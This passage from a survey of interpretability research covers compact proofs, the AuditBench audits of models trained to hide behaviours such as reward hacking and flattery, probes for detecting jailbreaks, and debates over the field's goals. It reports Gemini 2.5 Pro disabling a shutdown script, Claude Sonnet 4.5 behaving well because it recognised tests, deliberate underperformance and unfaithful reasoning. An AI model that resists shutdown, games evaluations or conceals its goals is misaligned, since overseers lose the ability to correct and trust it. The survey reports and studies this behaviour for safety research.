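|---|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 99.9% | 141 trillion | 1.1 billion |
| Use the separate paths | 95.3% | 34 million | 16,000 |
| Also use the account of the head | 70.2% | 2 million | 8,000 |

The last column shows roughly how many values a proof leaves to direct calculation because the explanation does not account for them. All the figures are averages or rounded estimates. Using the separate paths makes the proof about four million times shorter and loses less than 5 percentage points. The next step shortens the proof much less and loses 25 points, because the account of the head is only approximately true.

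An ordinary ablation might use average values for whatever the explanation leaves out, but a proof must use the most harmful values possible. Suppose that two parts of a model depend on the same number, and that whenever one contributes 0, the other contributes 10. Their total is always 10, but a proof that considers each part separately has to allow for a total of 0. Gross and colleagues strengthened their guarantees by separating out the average effect of such a shared number. Without that step, the guarantee in the last row fell from 70.2 to 34.9 per cent.

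They also found that more accurate explanations gave better guarantees for proofs of similar length. Guaranteed accuracy tended to be higher for models whose attention more closely followed number size alone, and in one group of proofs the closeness of this match accounted for 41 per cent of the variation in guaranteed accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a companion to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's paper, therefore recommends using compact proofs to grade any mechanistic explanation, with the guarantee measuring accuracy and the proof's length measuring simplicity.

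Such a grade would not by itself show that one explanation is uniquely right, because two rival explanations could receive similar grades. Gross and colleagues compared proofs that used more or less of a single explanation, and did not compare proofs based on rival ones. The guarantee also concerns whether the model gives right answers, so it would not improve with an explanation of the model's mistakes.

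The main obstacle to applying this approach to larger models is the unexplained remainder. If a calculation multiplies four quantities and each could be off by 10 per cent, the product could be off by 46 per cent, even if the errors usually cancel out. In these one-layer models, the table that determines attention is a product of several matrices, and a simple approximation of the whole table has only a small error. But when the researchers approximated each matrix separately and assumed the worst combination of errors, the possible error became orders of magnitude larger and the guarantee was worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors stay small in a real network. They suggest that future work could estimate typical errors instead of worst-case ones, though the result would no longer be a guarantee.

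## Whether either kind of explanation helps in practice

Researchers can test whether an explanation is useful even when they can't show that it is the only correct one. A useful explanation lets someone predict what a model will do on new inputs, find a hidden flaw, or repair one better than they could with simpler methods. In several tests from 2025 and 2026, methods that use a model's internals helped somewhat, but simpler methods usually did at least as well.

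### Finding a planted flaw

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a blind audit. They trained a model to pursue and conceal the objective of reward hacking, which means getting high scores by exploiting flaws in how a training process awards them. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model, and three found it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025 that some teams used interpretability tools productively, but this doesn't show that they needed the tools. Four teams and one model were too few to compare methods, and people who know the answer can't repeat the audit.

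In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent to run thousands of audits. They gave each copy of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained each behaviour in two ways, on example conversations or on documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a standard or a stricter method, which produced 56 models.

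The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the target model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to give ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them described the hidden behaviour. The table gives results for some of the tools, averaged over 16 audits of each model.

| Extra tool | What it does | Successful audits |
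|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.5% |
| Text completion | the target continues raw text instead of answering a user | 58.0% |
| User sampling | the target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling | the tool fixes the first words of the target's answer | 51.6% |
| Petri transcripts | the investigator reads conversations between the target and another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | the tool adds a direction associated with honest answers to the target's activations | 22.3% |

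The three best tools don't use the model's internals. For each, a second language model wrote a varied set of prompts. When the investigator had to write the prompts itself, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

Five tools did use internals: two kinds of steering, sparse autoencoders, and two ways of translating activations into words. On average, they raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned from documents and had standard training against confession. They made less than a point of difference on the corresponding models that had learned from conversations. On models with the stricter training, they lowered the rate by 3.5 points for documents and 3.8 for conversations. Over all 56 models, these changes roughly cancel out. Honesty steering accounts for much of the harm, and the other four tools average about 3 points better than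 chat alone. (The last two figures are simple arithmetic on the published averages.)

Sparse autoencoders did help in one case, a model that was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing particular laws. The investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 audits using chat alone, and in 8 when it used features related to AI governance and criticism of government to guide its questions. It did better still by prefilling with generated prompts, which succeeded in 15. This model was also one of 12 that Sheshadri and colleagues had used to develop their tools, so the autoencoders may do less well on an unfamiliar model.

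Sometimes a tool produced the right evidence but the investigator failed to use it. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator might get more from the same features. Honesty steering misled the investigator instead, because steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have.

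On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stricter training, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points. Flaws that arise during ordinary training could be even harder to find, because they may be more diffuse, whereas narrow training of this kind tends to change a small, readable part of a model's activations. Questioning a model also has limits. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 auditing game by Jordan Taylor and colleagues in which access to the models' outputs was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

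### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a more direct comparison. They wanted to detect when a user's prompt had a harmful purpose, including when the prompt contained a jailbreak, a piece of text meant to get round a model's safeguards. They used the 9-billion-weight version of Gemma 2 and compared two classifiers:

linear probe: score = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + b

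sparse probe: score = Σᵢ cᵢfᵢ + b, using only k features

Here x is the activation vector, f contains the strengths of the sparse autoencoder's features, and training sets the other numbers. The linear probe can use every number in the vector, so the researchers expected it to pick up accidental patterns in the training prompts. They expected a probe that uses a few meaningful features to work better on new kinds of prompts.

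They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with different jailbreaks. Some harmless prompts contained harmful text, for example in a request to repeat it in capitals or list synonyms for its key words. Each probe's score was the probability that it ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one.

The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and more than 0.999 on the new ones. The best single feature could not separate even the training prompts. With about 20 features, the sparse probe fitted the training data and did well on similar prompts but distinctly worse on the new ones, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

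They also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of each activation vector. It scored lower than a probe trained on the original vectors, by about 0.002 on familiar prompts and 0.04 to 0.05 on new ones. On new prompts, it would misrank about one pair in 20, while the original probe would misrank fewer than one in 1,000. The part of the activation that the autoencoder left out therefore mattered mainly on unfamiliar inputs, where a safety monitor most needs to work.

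The linear probe also uses the model's internals, so this result is evidence against one way of dividing activations into features, not against using internals in general. But a linear probe gives a score without an explanation. Smith and colleagues could not determine why the features did worse. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the autoencoder may have learned the relevant concepts badly.

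The features did help expose a flaw in the training data. An early version of the data contained questions only among the harmless prompts, and a feature for question marks was among the best at separating the two groups. The researchers removed this and other accidental differences before the comparison, so the linear probe also benefited from the autoencoder. They think they might never have noticed the problem with linear probes alone.

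Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods, such as looking at the texts a linear probe scored highest, could detect such flaws in data about as well as sparse autoencoders. According to Smith and colleagues, sparse probes rarely won across that study's many datasets, and did so mainly when many labels were wrong or there was little data. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how early results repeatedly favoured sparse autoencoders until the researchers looked harder for a strong alternative. Any reported benefit that lacks a comparison with a strong alternative should therefore be treated with caution. After these results, the Google DeepMind team deprioritised sparse autoencoders but kept them as a tool for exploration.

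### Repairing a model

Some earlier studies had used internal features to correct models. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* cites one in which circuits of features helped researchers remove bias from classifiers. In another, when labelled data were scarce, ablating features was better than other methods at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (search patterns used in programming). The paper objects that each study examined a single example and that not all of them made rigorous comparisons.

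A repair can also appear to work for the wrong reason. In an interview that Robert Wiblin recorded in July 2025, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, described an experiment in which David Bau's group edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to get to the tower, the edited model gave directions to Rome, suggesting that the edit had replaced a stored fact. But later work found that if a prompt mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model could answer "Rome". According to Nanda, the edit had added a very strong signal for Rome and left the original fact in place. The directions test could not show whether the edit had replaced the fact or overridden it, and only replacing it would be a safe way to remove dangerous knowledge.

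A more successful intervention corrected a test instead of a model. It is Nanda's leading example in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests had fallen to zero. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted from the model's activations a direction associated with awareness of being tested, and the rate rose to about 8 per cent.

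The team did not need a circuit or a full account of how the model recognises tests, and sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple steering. The steering only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, so the true rate could be higher than 8 per cent. It could also be lower if the steering itself caused some of the bad behaviour, as honesty steering caused false confessions in AuditBench.

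### What readable rules have achieved

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how the Google DeepMind team used a readable account of behaviour to predict and correct what a large model does. Gemini 2.5 Pro was working through maths problems on a computer when it was told it would be shut down before finishing. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after being asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its chain of thought, the text a model writes while working on a problem, and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority.

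This amounts to a rule that the model resists shutdown when the prompt leaves it unclear whether shutdown takes priority. The researchers tested the rule by stating that shutdown took priority, and the model always complied. It also complied when they said they would delete it and replace it with a better model, which is hard to reconcile with a wish to survive. The rule therefore let the researchers predict the model's behaviour on new prompts and correct it without examining its activations.

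The rule does not show how the model resolves the conflict internally, and a chain of thought can leave out the real cause of an answer. Nanda mentions models that said yes both when asked whether magnesium has a higher atomic number than aluminium and when asked the reverse. The models gave different arguments for each answer and never mentioned that the order of the names had influenced them. The results of changing the prompt, as the researchers did with Gemini, are therefore better evidence than the chain of thought alone.

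The guesses in AuditBench are also readable rules. One target model gave Anthropic employees, and no one else, only positive feedback. User sampling with generated prompts produced imaginary users who claimed to work there. The investigator then posed as employees of different companies, asked the model for feedback, and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 audits of one version and 14 of 16 of another. No internal tool helped with this behaviour.

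There is less evidence that automatically extracted rules help in practice. Nguyen's n-gram counts led to a practical test for overfitting, though the test doesn't depend on the rules being faithful. The study of GloVE could not show that its rules help people predict a safety model's verdicts. Friedman and colleagues correctly predicted that distractors would weaken a feature in GPT-2 small, but their rules don't extend to predicting the model's next word. MechaRule's anchored rules help an experimenter predict the effects of damaging a channel, but they don't show how to fix a wrong answer.

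Sovrano's recovery of planted rules comes closest to an audit. But RuleSHAP started with the ratings that triggered the behaviour, whereas an auditor has to work out which properties of a prompt might matter. None of the 13 set-ups in AuditBench gave the investigator a tool for extracting rules, so its results can't be used to compare such a tool with prompting or sparse autoencoders. Adding a set-up with one would be a fairly simple experiment.

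### How much of a model an explanation must cover

Researchers were arguing about the standard for usefulness before most of these tests. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, an online dialogue from around the end of 2023, discusses a measure of how much an explanation accounts for:

share explained = (L₀ − Lₑ) / (L₀ − Lₘ)

An explanation can be scored by substituting it for what it explains and measuring how much of the model's improvement in loss over a crude baseline remains. In an invented example, a baseline that uses only word frequencies has a loss of 7, an older model 2.1 and a newer one 2.0. An explanation of the newer model that reaches a loss of 2.1 scores 4.9/5, or 98 per cent, but it may cover only what the older model could already do. One participant in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* made this argument about GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and estimated that an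 explanation would need to score about 99 per cent to capture the abilities that matter for safety.

The best explanations at the time fell far short of that. The participants thought strict induction accounted for 10 to 20 per cent of what an induction head contributes. For a head in GPT-2 small that suppresses copying, the figure was 77 per cent, or 30 to 40 per cent for a more specific account.

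Another participant replied that the newer model does better mostly because it is right in a few crucial places where the older one is wrong. If so, someone who wants to know why a model refuses a request could study that behaviour and ignore most of the rest. The same participant accepted that ruling out deception by listing all of a model's features would need about 99.9 per cent coverage. The coverage needed therefore depends on whether someone wants to find a problem or prove that there isn't one.

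### Whether to study the parts or the whole

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that mechanistic interpretability starts at the wrong level. It compares a language model to the weather, which also involves countless weak interactions and which meteorologists forecast without tracking individual molecules. It also argues that compressing terabytes of weights into a paragraph is unlikely to be possible without losing the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. This objection applies to short rules at least as much as to circuits. The essay quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could tell whether an image contained a pedestrian, someone would have solved that problem long ago.

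However, an explanation of one behaviour doesn't have to compress the whole model, so this argument works best against claims of complete understanding. The essay's case against narrower claims rests on the field's record. For example, a 2023 DeepMind study took months to find a group of components behind one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, and the explanation held up less well when the task's format changed slightly. The essay describes the returns from interpretability as "roughly nonexistent". *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, from Stanford, considers that kind of judgement unfair. It credits the discovery of induction heads with improvements to other model designs, and lists several more examples. But these mostly concern performance, so they do not answer doubts about safety.

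AI Frontiers recommends starting with patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach called representation engineering, which the essay's author uses. The linear probe for harmful intent and the steering of Sonnet 4.5 both support this advice, since each used a single direction without requiring a circuit. But honesty steering, another method of this kind, was the least effective tool in AuditBench, so starting with these patterns does not guarantee a better result.

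### Complete or partial understanding

Amodei wants detailed understanding mainly because a deceptive model would hide its deception from anyone who only questioned it. He compares questioning such a model to asking people whether they are terrorists. He hopes for something like an MRI scan that would reveal most of a model's problems, and in 2025 he expected the field to get there within five to ten years. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. At the time, its researchers had found about 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and Amodei believed that even a small model might contain a billion concepts. AuditBench, which has several Anthropic authors, suggests that in February 2026 internal tools were still far from detecting most problems reliably, at least when an AI agent used them.

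*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 essay from the research on weight-sparse transformers, argues that full understanding is also worth aiming for because future systems may be very different from current ones, and someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of noticing when it is about to fail. The essay compares simpler methods to fixing software by changing settings until the fault disappears. According to the essay, every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests the author can devise, but this leaves room for measurable progress. For example, researchers might learn from an interpretable version of GPT-1 how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

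A commenter on the essay replied that nobody could keep every detail of a large model in mind. Even a complete answer to one question would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model invalidates it, and backup components like those in GPT-2 small make that difficult. The commenter saw little difference between the ambitious and less ambitious approaches if the aim is only to give more reliable answers, but still wanted researchers to pursue most of these projects, partly because they may carry over better to future systems.

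Nanda once shared the larger ambition, but he told Wiblin that it was probably dead because he saw no way to reach a deep and reliable understanding before companies deploy human-level systems. He now expects interpretability to be one imperfect safeguard among several. He thinks identifying 90 per cent of the concepts a model uses, 90 per cent of the time, would still be valuable. Wiblin pointed out that deception could be in the part researchers don't understand, and Nanda answered that no field of safety research can offer certainty.

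Nanda therefore wants researchers to choose a measurable task connected to a real safety problem, try prompting, steering and probes first, and develop complicated methods only when those fail. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that this favours methods that outscore simple ones over methods that produce understanding. A commenter on Nanda's post added that nobody could have planned Newton's or Darwin's discoveries by working backwards from their uses. Nanda's team accepts that open-ended research may produce more of the large breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of this research the field needs. But they think researchers already favour it because they enjoy it, so the next person to join the field should lean towards work on measurable tasks.

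The disagreement is smaller in practice than it seems from the essays. Lindsey's team, which produced the Sonnet 4.5 result, usually starts by exploring a puzzling behaviour with whatever tools are available, and uses a measurable task mainly as a final check.

In their survey, Barez and colleagues treat the pragmatic and ambitious programmes as two of six research orientations, each with its own trade-offs. Their central question is whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They argue that behavioural safety measures are not robust against failures such as deception, but they find it unclear whether current mechanistic methods can deal with the failures that behavioural methods miss. They count false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of the research, and they list as an open problem the question of when anyone needs a mechanistic explanation.
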